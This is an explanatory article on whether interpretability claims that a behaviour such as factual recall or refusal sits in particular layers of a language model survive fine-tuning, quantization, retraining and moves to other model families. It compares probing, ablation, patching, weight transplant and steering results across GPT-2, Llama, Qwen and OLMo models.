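# Do claims that a behaviour lives in particular layers of a language model survive changes to the model?

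## What it means to say that a behaviour lives in certain layers

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by what happens inside it. Much of their work on language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, concludes that a behaviour depends on a particular part of the model. This is called a localization claim. For example, a paper might claim that a model recalls facts in its middle layers, refuses harmful requests by way of one direction in its activations, or produces toxic text through a small set of neurons. But developers keep training their models further, compressing them and replacing them with bigger ones, so a claim about one version may not hold for the next.

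Research on factual recall shows how hard it is to judge whether a claim about layers holds in other models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, recalls facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. The effect they measured on the tokens naming the subject was strongest at layer 15. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In GPT and Llama models, the effect again came mainly from the MLP component of the early layers, but in models built on Alibaba's Qwen it came from the attention component. Either Qwen recalls facts in a different place, or the test measures something different in Qwen. We can't tell which without knowing what the original claim meant, and "the facts are in layer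 15" can mean several things.

Few localization claims have been tested against this problem. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) observes that most studies of circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) cover a single model, and often a single checkpoint, which is one saved version of the model's weights.

### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers: stacks of processing steps, or layers, with the same structure throughout. At each token position the model keeps a long vector of numbers, h. It starts as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer l then adds two things to it:

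h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel to bring in information from earlier token positions. The MLP part, which consists of neurons, transforms the information already at each position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into its prediction.

In the formula, each layer can only add to the vector, not overwrite it. Layer 3's contribution is therefore still in the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between adds its opposite. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, along which researchers can measure or change a property.

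The layer where a behaviour appears also depends on the token position. Information about the Space Needle starts out at the tokens of its name, and attention has to carry it to the end of the prompt before the model can answer. The peak at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL was for the last token of the subject's name, not for every token. To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers also use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total. Layer 15 of 48 has a relative depth of about 0.31, which Meng and colleagues call "middle" and Choe and colleagues call "early".

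A model's weights are the numbers set during training, which stay fixed while the model runs. Pretraining sets them first, using a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training, for example to make the model follow instructions. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves memory and compute by training only small added matrices. Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits. Pruning deletes weights, or whole heads and neurons, that seem to contribute little. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so running the same recipe with two different seeds gives two independent models.

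Each behaviour also needs a definition that yields a number. Refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model explicitly refuses. Toxicity is the average score an automatic classifier gives the model's continuations of a set of prompts. Factual recall is the probability the model assigns to the right completion, or how often it ranks that completion first. The choice of scorer can change the result. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts for both explicit refusal and safety. The two scores disagreed on roughly one in ten responses, mostly because a response was safe without containing a refusal.

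### Five claims behind one phrase

The easiest claim to establish is that a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict a property from the activations at layer k. A researcher collects these activations for prompts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits the probe to them, usually by logistic regression. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new prompts, or its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

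A high probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues applied probes trained on the original models to six versions that almost never refused after fine-tuning, and the probes still scored between 0.75 and 0.995. Probes also separated the same prompts nearly as well in three pretrained models without safety training (0.907 to 0.944) as in their safety-trained counterparts (0.946 to 0.976). The information the probes detected therefore came largely from pretraining, and it remained after the models had mostly stopped refusing.

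Ablation tests a stronger claim, that the behaviour needs layer k. The researcher removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, and records how far the behaviour score falls. To remove one direction w, of length 1, from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Random directions serve as a control, since almost any damage to a network can hurt it.

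A small drop in the score doesn't show that the model didn't need the information, because the information may still be there. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed the direction that a probe had found and then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the old accuracy in every case Jiang checked. For example, suppose the activation contains the same quantity twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy makes the probe fail but leaves the second copy intact, and whether the behaviour suffers depends on which copy the later layers use. Jiang then removed up to 256 directions, one after another, from two small pretrained models fine-tuned to track whether a string of bits has an odd or even sum. The models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their above-chance accuracy, compared with under 3 per cent for random deletions of the same size. Removing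 a single direction had shown almost no effect on the same task.

Activation patching works in the opposite direction: the researcher restores something and watches whether the behaviour comes back. The version for facts, causal tracing, takes three runs. In the clean run the model sees "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts Seattle. In the corrupted run, random noise on the embeddings of the subject's tokens spoils the prediction. The third run repeats the corrupted one but puts back a single clean activation, at one layer and one token, and lets the model compute on from there. The indirect effect of that activation is

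IE = P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

and the total effect, P(Seattle | no noise) − P(Seattle | noise), says how much damage there was to repair. Over 1,000 facts Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the one activation at layer 15 won back 8.7 of them. When they restored only the output of an MLP at the subject's last token, the best result was 6.6 points; for attention it was 1.6.

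That alone doesn't show that the fact is stored in layer 15. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a clean activation includes the contributions of every earlier layer, so restoring it can work even if the decisive step happened in one of those layers. This kind of patching shows that an activation is sufficient to repair the behaviour in that prompt, but not that it is necessary.

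A successful repair also doesn't reveal what the activation contains. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied an attention head in a Qwen model that mattered for arithmetic with clock times. Restoring the head's activation repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating it. Quirke then moved the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. The corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so whatever the head carried was broader than the operation.

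The two runs in a patching experiment can also come from two models, for instance a model before and after fine-tuning. Even then, the test doesn't locate the weights that training changed. For that one needs a weight transplant: take two models of the same architecture, copy the weights of one component c from the tuned model into the base model, and run the result. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, score c by the share of the gap it closes,

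E(c) = [F(base with c from tuned) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

where F measures how closely an activation partway through the model lines up with a direction for following the instruction. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives a clear statement of the difference from patching. A patched activation arrives ready-made, while a transplanted component has to compute a fresh output from what the receiving model supplies.

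Patching and transplants can locate the same behaviour in different layers. When Sun and colleagues studied how a small Llama model follows an instruction to write in capitals, patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, while transplants identified neurons in the shallow layers. They consider these results consistent because the shallow neurons may produce a signal that the middle heads gather and pass on. Transplants measure only the difference between two models, so a component that fine-tuning left unchanged scores zero, however much the behaviour depends on it.

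The last claim is a practical one, that layer k is the best place to act on the behaviour. Editing changes the weights of one layer, for example so that the model names a new city for the Space Needle, and the measure is how far the probability of the new answer rises. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. The usual choice of direction is a difference in means:

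v(l) = mean of h(l) over prompts with the property − mean of h(l) over matched prompts without it

The researcher steers one layer at a time by replacing its activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is its strength, and records how the behaviour changes for each layer.

Steering can't show that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour at the layer where steering works best. That layer depends on the steering strength, α. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which steers the language a Llama model replies in, a strength of 1 was enough at early layers, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. Steering can also fail at a layer where probes do well. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes a case where the effect of steering one such layer faded within a few layers, though the effect of steering a whole range of layers lasted to the output. Steering can also work where ablation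 has no effect. According to *Perturbation Probing* (2026), removing up to 200 language-related neurons at any layer of Qwen3-4B never switched the output to Chinese, but adding a direction at layer 18 or 19 did.

The tests sometimes agree. On simple word tasks such as plurals and antonyms, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that the best layers for patching largely overlapped with those for steering, for instance layers 14 to 22 in a Mistral model.

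### An invented model with four layers

A made-up case shows how five valid tests can give different answers. Suppose a four-layer model replies in French when the prompt is "Answer in French:", and this behaviour is scored from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned model scores 1, and its base model scores 0.4.

The embedding of the word "French" contains a weak request signal of 0.2. Fine-tuning changed only layer 1, which now adds 0.8 to this signal; in the base model it adds nothing. Layer 2 copies the signal to the last token, the colon. Layer 3 doubles the signal, up to a maximum of 1, and turns it into a push towards French words, provided the colon is also present. Layer 4 removes leftovers from the running sum. If the signal and the colon are present but the push is missing, layer 4 also adds a push of 0.8.

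The probe has to distinguish French requests from English ones at the colon. Ablation removes one layer's contribution. Patching runs the model on an unrelated text, with no "French" and no colon, and inserts one layer's contribution from the clean run. The transplant copies one layer's weights into the base model. Steering adds the difference in means, at half strength, at the colon of "Answer in English:".

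| Layer | Probe accuracy | Score lost by ablation | Score regained by patching | Gap closed by transplant | Score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 85% | 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |

The probe points to layer 4, patching to layer 3, ablation and steering to layer 2, and the transplant to layer 1. All of these results are correct, but small changes in the set-up would also change them. At full strength, steering would work equally well at layers 2, 3 and 4. If the patching experiment restored the whole running sum at the colon, rather than one layer's contribution, layer 2 would be enough, because the sum at that point already includes the colon.

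### Running sums and backups

Two features of the invented model are common in real ones. The first is the running sum, which keeps a signal created in layer 1 available to everything above it. The layers where a signal arises, is easiest to read and turns into output can therefore be far apart. In a layer-by-layer comparison on bracket counting, Jiang found such a gap in all three pretrained models. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, the probe did best at layer 11, but removing its direction hurt performance most at layer 7. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the corresponding layers were 22 and 9.

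The second feature is backup, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Hydra Effect* when they ablated one attention layer and another compensated. The best-known case is in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. Yet Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three shifts the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. An ordinary ablation study would underrate the main heads and could miss the backups. Gong and colleagues found the backups by measuring how much the effect of ablating each head grows once the main three are gone.

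Whether such backups really switch on is now in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were active all along. They worked with four models that judge statements true or false, and varied the signal from the one or two neurons that matter most for the verdict. Let λ be 1 when that signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of a later component then follows a straight line,

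E(λ) = own + γλ

and for 52 of the 81 components in their sample the slope γ was reliably negative. Such a component pushes against the main signal in normal operation. Take the signal away and the opposition goes with it, which from outside looks like repair. For a localization claim the practical upshot is the same on either account: a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

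### The dispute over where knowledge sits

Research on factual knowledge shows why these claims need to be kept separate. Meng and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and supported this by editing facts there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in another model, GPT-J. Many appeared to be stored outside the layers where editing succeeds, and the tracing results barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. Both papers' results can be true, as in the four-layer model, because tracing measures what restores an answer and editing measures what can replace it. But neither kind of result can be inferred from the other.

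Choe and colleagues ran into the problem within a single model family. Restoring early attention outputs in Qwen brought back the right answer, which made attention look decisive. They then excluded the same attention layers from the repair by holding them at their corrupted values, and the repair worked almost as well as before. They thought the second test hadn't suppressed attention enough, so they used a third, which blocks a component's output completely. This test again favoured attention. They may be right, but a backup route would produce the same pair of results.

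When a behaviour's location seems to differ between GPT-2 and Qwen, or between a model and its fine-tuned version, the first thing to check is whether both measurements used the same test, on the same kind of component, at the same token position. If they didn't, the apparent shift may come from the difference in measurement, and the location may be the same in both models.

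## When a location counts as the same after a model change

Suppose a 36-layer model stops refusing harmful requests when a researcher ablates the MLP of layer 12. The developer then fine-tunes the model, and another company builds a new one with 48 layers. Repeating the test on these two models might single out layer 12 again, or layer 16, or an attention head at layer 30. Whether the original claim has survived depends on how closely the new location must match the old one.

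### Five grades of survival

If refusal is located in an MLP at layer 12 of a 36-layer model, the strictest standard counts the location as the same after a change only if it is still layer 12. A looser standard requires the same relative depth, so layer 16 of a 48-layer model would count because it is also a third of the way up. A still looser one requires the same kind of component, an MLP, at any depth. The next requires only that refusal still lie along the same vector in activation space. The loosest requires only that something in the new model play the role the MLP did, even if it is an attention head at layer 30.

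A model that passes a stricter grade doesn't always pass the looser ones. Every layer adds to the same running sum, so a direction can survive even if a different layer now writes it. It is therefore better to report the result for each grade than to report only the strictest one a model passes.

This scheme adapts the five "axes of correspondence" between models in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025): function, position, development (when in training a component forms), relations to other components, and configuration (where something lies in weight or activation space). Trott splits position into absolute and relative, which gives the grades for layer number and relative depth. Direction is a case of configuration, and role is what Trott calls function. Trott treats function as the minimum requirement, because components that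 do different jobs are not the same mechanism, wherever they are in the model. In Trott's experiment, a type of attention head formed at closely similar times in models trained from different seeds, but its position varied more.

The role grade can become impossible to fail, because any model that still refuses must contain something that produces refusals. Saying that the role survives is informative only if the researcher sets a test in advance. For example, the test could require that ablating the new component halves the refusal rate, while ablating random components of the same size barely changes it.

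### Which grades fit which change

| Change | Layer number | Relative depth | Kind of component | Direction | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or pruning that keeps every layer | Yes | Adds nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantization | Yes | Adds nothing | Yes | Yes, after undoing any rotation | Yes |
| New seed, same recipe | Yes | Adds nothing | Yes | Only through a fitted map | Yes |
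| Different size or family | Not directly | Yes, roughly | Yes | Only through a fitted map | Yes |

Fine-tuning and quantization start from existing weights, so layer 12 of the new version descends from layer 12 of the old one, and the two versions normally share an activation space. Retraining from a new seed keeps the number of layers but produces a different activation space. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that one can rotate a model's activations, adjust its weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs, so the axes of the space are arbitrary.

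Some quantization methods, including *QuaRot* (2024) and *ConQuR* (2026), rotate a model's activations to make them easier to store in few bits. The rotation doesn't change what the model computes, but it can turn a direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and comparing those two directly gives a similarity of zero. Researchers therefore have to undo the rotation before comparing directions in the two models.

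Two families may not even use activation vectors of the same length. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore fit a linear map between models A and B on neutral text,

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

so that a steering direction v from model A becomes Mv in model B. (Probes need a map fitted the other way.) Among a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, translated probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Translated steering directions kept only 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target's own directions, and part of that loss may come from the map. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), which used an orthogonal map, in essence a rotation, translated directions trailed native ones by 5.6 points on average. Between families, then, "the same direction" means the same after translation, and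 a poor translation can look like a lost direction.

Relative depth is also only approximate. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models using 2,048 web texts. For each text, they found the ten others with the most similar activations at a given layer, then counted how many of these neighbours any two layers shared. In every pair of models, layers at roughly proportional depths shared more neighbours than other layers did. But the early layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B and the 32-layer Mistral-7B corresponded almost one to one, and it was mostly in the middle that several Llama layers corresponded to fewer Mistral layers. A claim about layer 10 may therefore carry over between these two models better by layer number than by relative depth, which is 0.31 in Mistral and 0.13 in Llama.

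### Four measures and their chance levels

The simplest measure is how far the peak, the layer where a test gives its strongest result, moves after the change. This works badly when scores are similar across layers. Sadeghi and Becker picked one layer per model in advance, about 44% of the way through. When they later tried ten depths, the average probe score at the chosen layer was within 0.004 AUROC of the best. With differences that small, the peak can move many layers for trivial reasons. A range covering every layer that scores within measurement error of the best is more informative.

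To compare two ranges, researchers can use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of layers in both by the number in either. Layers 10–15 and 13–18 have three in common out of nine, an index of 0.33. How impressive is that? A six-layer range can start at 31 places in a 36-layer model, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 ways to place two of them. They share at least one layer whenever their starting points differ by five or less, which happens in

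31 + 2 × (30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26) = 311

placements, or about 32 per cent. The average Jaccard index over all 961 is 0.14. For two twelve-layer ranges, each a third of the model, the chance of some overlap rises to 443 in 625, or 71 per cent.

This is why claims about "the middle layers" replicate so easily. If the middle means the central half of the model, a randomly chosen layer falls there half the time, and random layers from three models all fall there one time in eight. The term is also used loosely, as the two labels for layer 15 of GPT-2 XL showed. Even a result that beats these odds may not be specific to refusal. If sentiment and grammar also peak in the middle under the same test, the result reflects the test or the architecture, so an unrelated behaviour is a better control than a random layer.

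For directions the usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a space of d dimensions, the cosines of random pairs scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a random baseline of ±0.03. In one of its comparisons, steering directions taken from text and from images had cosines of 0.14 to 0.60 for five of eight concepts. All of these are well above chance, but that is a low bar. The squared cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which is 2 per cent at 0.14 and 36 per cent at 0.60.

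Rank correlation compares whole profiles by ranking the layers by score in each model and correlating the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. If the models differ in depth, one first has to match their layers by relative depth. Neighbouring layers share most of their running sum, so 36 layers provide far fewer than 36 independent observations. In Wolfram and Schein's comparison, a test that treated every pair of layers as independent gave p-values of at most 0.0000008. When they resampled in blocks that kept neighbouring layers together, the largest p-value was 0.0048, about 6,000 times higher. Their conclusion still held, but one based on a weaker pattern might not have.

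### How much the answer moves when the model doesn't

Rewording a prompt can move a location even when the model stays the same. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The trace gave layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a sentence about the city's most iconic structure. Three wordings of the Space Needle fact gave layers 18, 14 and 14. Three layers drawn at random from the model's 48 would span about 24 on average, so the eight-layer spread for the Eiffel Tower is not pure noise. Benz and colleagues concluded that the traces tend towards a region but don't reliably pick out a single layer. These results come from a handful of individual prompts, though, and an average over many facts should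 be steadier.

The result also depends on the choice of test, and averaging doesn't correct for this. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with two ways of corrupting the prompt. They either added random noise to the subject's embeddings, as in the original experiment, or replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. The MLPs showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement and was two to five times lower across settings. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, which could distort the results. However, they don't dismiss the noise results as illusory, and replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

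They also varied how they scored a repair. When they corrupted the input with noise and used the probability of the right answer as the score, patching had 1.74 times as much effect at the subject's last token as at its middle tokens. When they instead used the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers, the ratio fell to 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more. Restoring five neighbouring MLPs together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects, so restoring several layers at once makes a weak peak look strong.

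Methods that search for whole circuits are even less stable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran a popular search method repeatedly on GPT-2 Small and two small Llama models, each time redrawing the example prompts at random from the same set. The resulting circuits, which are sets of connections between components, had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 per cent of their connections. In one Llama model, changing two search settings while keeping the data fixed produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index under redrawing is above 0.8.

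Some of this variation comes from the search and some from the model itself. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used a better way of scoring connections to reduce the effect of redrawing prompts, but rewording the prompts still caused large differences. On a task where GPT-2 Small matches a verb to a singular or plural subject, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Méloux and colleagues had found that rewording changed circuits fairly little, with an index of 0.799, but they didn't reword the prompts for this task. If Wu and colleagues are right, a behaviour can have several locations in one unchanged model, and the mix of prompts determines which of them a study reports.

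One remedy, used by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) in *Certified Circuits*, is to run the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that appear consistently. On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits did as well as the ordinary ones with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. It is better to look for these stable components in the next model than for the output of a single search.

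The direction found for a behaviour can also vary with the method and data used to find it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares directions from a difference in means with directions from logistic regression. Their average cosine was 0.94 to 0.99 in three cases, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model. Directions can vary much more when the data changes. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares directions for the same cue in one Qwen model, measured on different datasets and each at its own chosen layer. Their cosines were only 0.30 to 0.64.

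### When a shift counts

A shift in location between two models counts only if it is larger than the shifts the same test produces within one model. Researchers can measure the shifts within a model by repeating the test with redrawn and reworded prompts and recording how far apart the results are. They need to do this in both the old and new models because the noise can differ. Méloux and colleagues, for example, found that circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small. The shift between the models should exceed, say, 95 per cent of the shifts within them.

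If the trace for one Eiffel Tower prompt moved from layer 16 to layer 20 after fine-tuning, that would not show that fine-tuning caused the shift, because rewording the prompt alone moves the trace as far. If the researcher instead traced 100 facts in each model, and the peaks scattered independently with a standard deviation of four layers, like the three Eiffel Tower results, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.6 layers. A four-layer shift in the average would then be hard to attribute to chance.

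The corruption, the score and the number of layers restored have to be the same in both models, because changing them can move all 100 results in the same direction. Even with identical settings, noise that ruins one model's answer might leave another's intact. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise a model can still recover the right answer, which leaves nothing for patching to repair. One should therefore check the total effect in both models before comparing layers.

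A shift smaller than the noise between repeated traces doesn't prove that the location survived. If traces of an unchanged model range over eight layers, the test could easily miss a real move of four layers. To claim survival, a study has to show that its test would have detected a move large enough to matter, and that the locations in the two models are closer than chance would explain.

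## Factual recall: from GPT-2 to Llama, Qwen and OLMo

In 2022 Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in the MLPs of its middle layers while it processes the last token of the subject's name. Part of their evidence was the causal tracing result described earlier, in which restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered about four times as much as restoring attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time.

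They then ran a severing test, which restores a clean activation as before but keeps that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring activations from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring those from higher layers worked about as well as before. The MLPs in between must have been adding something needed to produce the answer. Severing attention instead of the MLPs did not cause this change.

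Meng and colleagues concluded that each MLP in the middle range adds remembered properties of the subject to the running sum, and that attention in higher layers copies the total to the end of the prompt. They saw no special role for any single layer in the range and conjectured that any MLP in it could store any fact. Their account would therefore still hold if recall happened a layer or two earlier or later in another model, but not if attention did the recall instead of MLPs.

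Their own appendix contains a hint of such a move. In it, they traced GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and two models from the research group EleutherAI, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The MLP effect at the subject's last token appeared in all four, though at different layers. But attention in the first few layers mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Attention may store more of the facts in these two models, or it may only have to gather the subject's name more quickly, because they have 28 and 44 layers while GPT-2 XL has 48.

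### Seventeen models and three tests

Choe and colleagues tested the claim on models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters: GPT-2 in four sizes, GPT-J, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models and four R1-Distill models from DeepSeek. For each model, they used 100 facts it got right from CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues built for editing experiments.

Three of the four DeepSeek models here are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its much larger R1 model, and the fourth is a Llama model trained the same way, so they are not an independent family. Counting the three Qwen-based ones, eight of the 17 models are Qwen models or their descendants. If a DeepSeek model behaves like the model it was made from, as the Llama-based one did, that suggests the pattern survives fine-tuning, not that a new family shares it.

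The restoration test favoured early attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model of the same size, with the effect concentrated in the fourth layer. When Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated, the contrast with GPT and Llama disappeared:

| Model | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
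| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Severing the MLPs removed most of the effect in all four models. Severing attention had a larger effect in GPT-2 XL, the model used for the original MLP claim, than in the other three. Choe and colleagues attribute the small losses from severing attention to information arriving by another path.

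Choe and colleagues' knockout test sets the outputs of up to five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token, then measures how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens relate to the subject. A token counted as related if it was close in meaning to a word from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early MLPs caused a large drop in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. Knocking out early attention also caused a large drop in the two Qwen-based models. They concluded that Qwen stores a substantial part of its facts in early attention.

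The knockout shows that Qwen needs early attention to recall facts, but it doesn't show that the facts are stored there. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) had already described a mechanism in GPT models that could produce all three results. Early attention gathers the subject's name at its last token, and MLPs (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J) then look up the fact.

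In the Space Needle example, restoring clean attention outputs gives the last token the full name, which the MLPs can use to retrieve "Seattle". Severing attention has little effect if the restored activation already includes the name, whereas severing the MLPs prevents the lookup. Knocking out early attention leaves the MLPs with "Needle" but not "Space", so attention is essential here even though it stores no facts.

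One of Choe and colleagues' own experiments counts against this explanation. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 facts about subjects with one-token names, where there is nothing to gather, and the effects were still concentrated in early attention, so something else must contribute too. They compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these consistently distinguished Qwen from the other models.

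The results also don't divide neatly by model family. The knockout test pointed to early attention in Llama-3.2-3B, and the restoration test suggested that early attention plays a large role in GPT-2 Large. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

### How different is Qwen?

Qwen looks less unusual when more facts are tested per model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, started from 1,209 facts and kept, for each model, the several hundred it answered correctly. In both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the main effect at the subject's last token came from MLPs in the early-to-middle layers. Qwen also had a secondary effect from early attention.

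Early attention also matters in other model families. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, used a gradient-based approximation of patching on several Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. In all of them, both MLPs and attention in the early layers mattered at the subject's tokens. Most likely, Qwen recalls facts with the help of early MLPs, as the other families do, but early attention contributes more than it does in Llama. The evidence doesn't justify saying that Qwen recalls facts in a different location.

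Park and Jo also tested masked diffusion models, a much larger change than a new model family. These models learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. LLaDA-8B was trained this way from scratch, while Dream-7B started from Qwen2.5's weights. Both had the same early MLP site as the ordinary models. Zeroing the MLPs gave almost the same profile across layers as causal tracing did, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98.

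Recall in LLaDA depended on the same location as in Llama despite the new training method, but less strongly. When Park and Jo split each model's facts into thirds by confidence, the best restoration recovered 17 to 31 per cent of the lost probability in LLaDA, compared with 65 to 86 per cent in Llama.

Replacing the subject's name with a picture can make more difference than changing the model. Venhoff and colleagues studied three LLaVA-style models, each built by connecting an image encoder to a Llama model and fine-tuning the result. When the subject appeared as an image, the early site was inactive and only later layers at the end of the prompt contributed. These models don't identify the subject until the middle layers or later, after the MLPs that would look up the facts.

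To check this explanation, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that the original Llama models answered correctly but the LLaVA models got wrong. Copying the early MLP outputs from Llama into LLaVA fixed 35 per cent of the errors on average, compared with 16 per cent when the outputs were inserted at random positions. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had far more training on images, used the early site for images as well. So a claim about where a model recalls facts can hold for text and fail for images.

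### Before and after instruction tuning

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, ran the same causal trace on three pairs of models. Each pair was a base model, which has had only pretraining, and a version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. One pair was OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. Kwon and colleagues restored whole activations at the subject's last token, so their results are about whole layers and can't distinguish MLPs from attention. For each model, they looked for the six consecutive layers with the largest total effect, to edit facts there (whether that is the best place to edit is a separate question).

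Of the 100 CounterFact prompts tried on each model, between 41 and 62 counted as valid, meaning that the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 0.01.

| Model | Layers in model | Valid prompts, base and tuned | Best range, base | Best range, tuned | Layers in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 52 and 51 | 8–13 | 9–14 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 62 and 58 | 2–7 | 3–8 | 5 of 6 |
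| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 48 and 41 | 6–11 | 12–17 | 0 of 6 |

Two six-layer ranges placed at random in a 32-layer model share at least five layers in 79 of 729 cases, or 11 per cent. The chance of this happening in both OLMo and Llama by luck is about 1 per cent. The one-layer shifts may not be real. In the base OLMo model, the effects at layers 8 to 13 add up to 1.886, and those at layers 9 to 14 add up to 1.880. In base Llama, the totals for the two candidate ranges are 1.538 and 1.533. With differences that small, a slightly different set of prompts could have given identical ranges before and after tuning.

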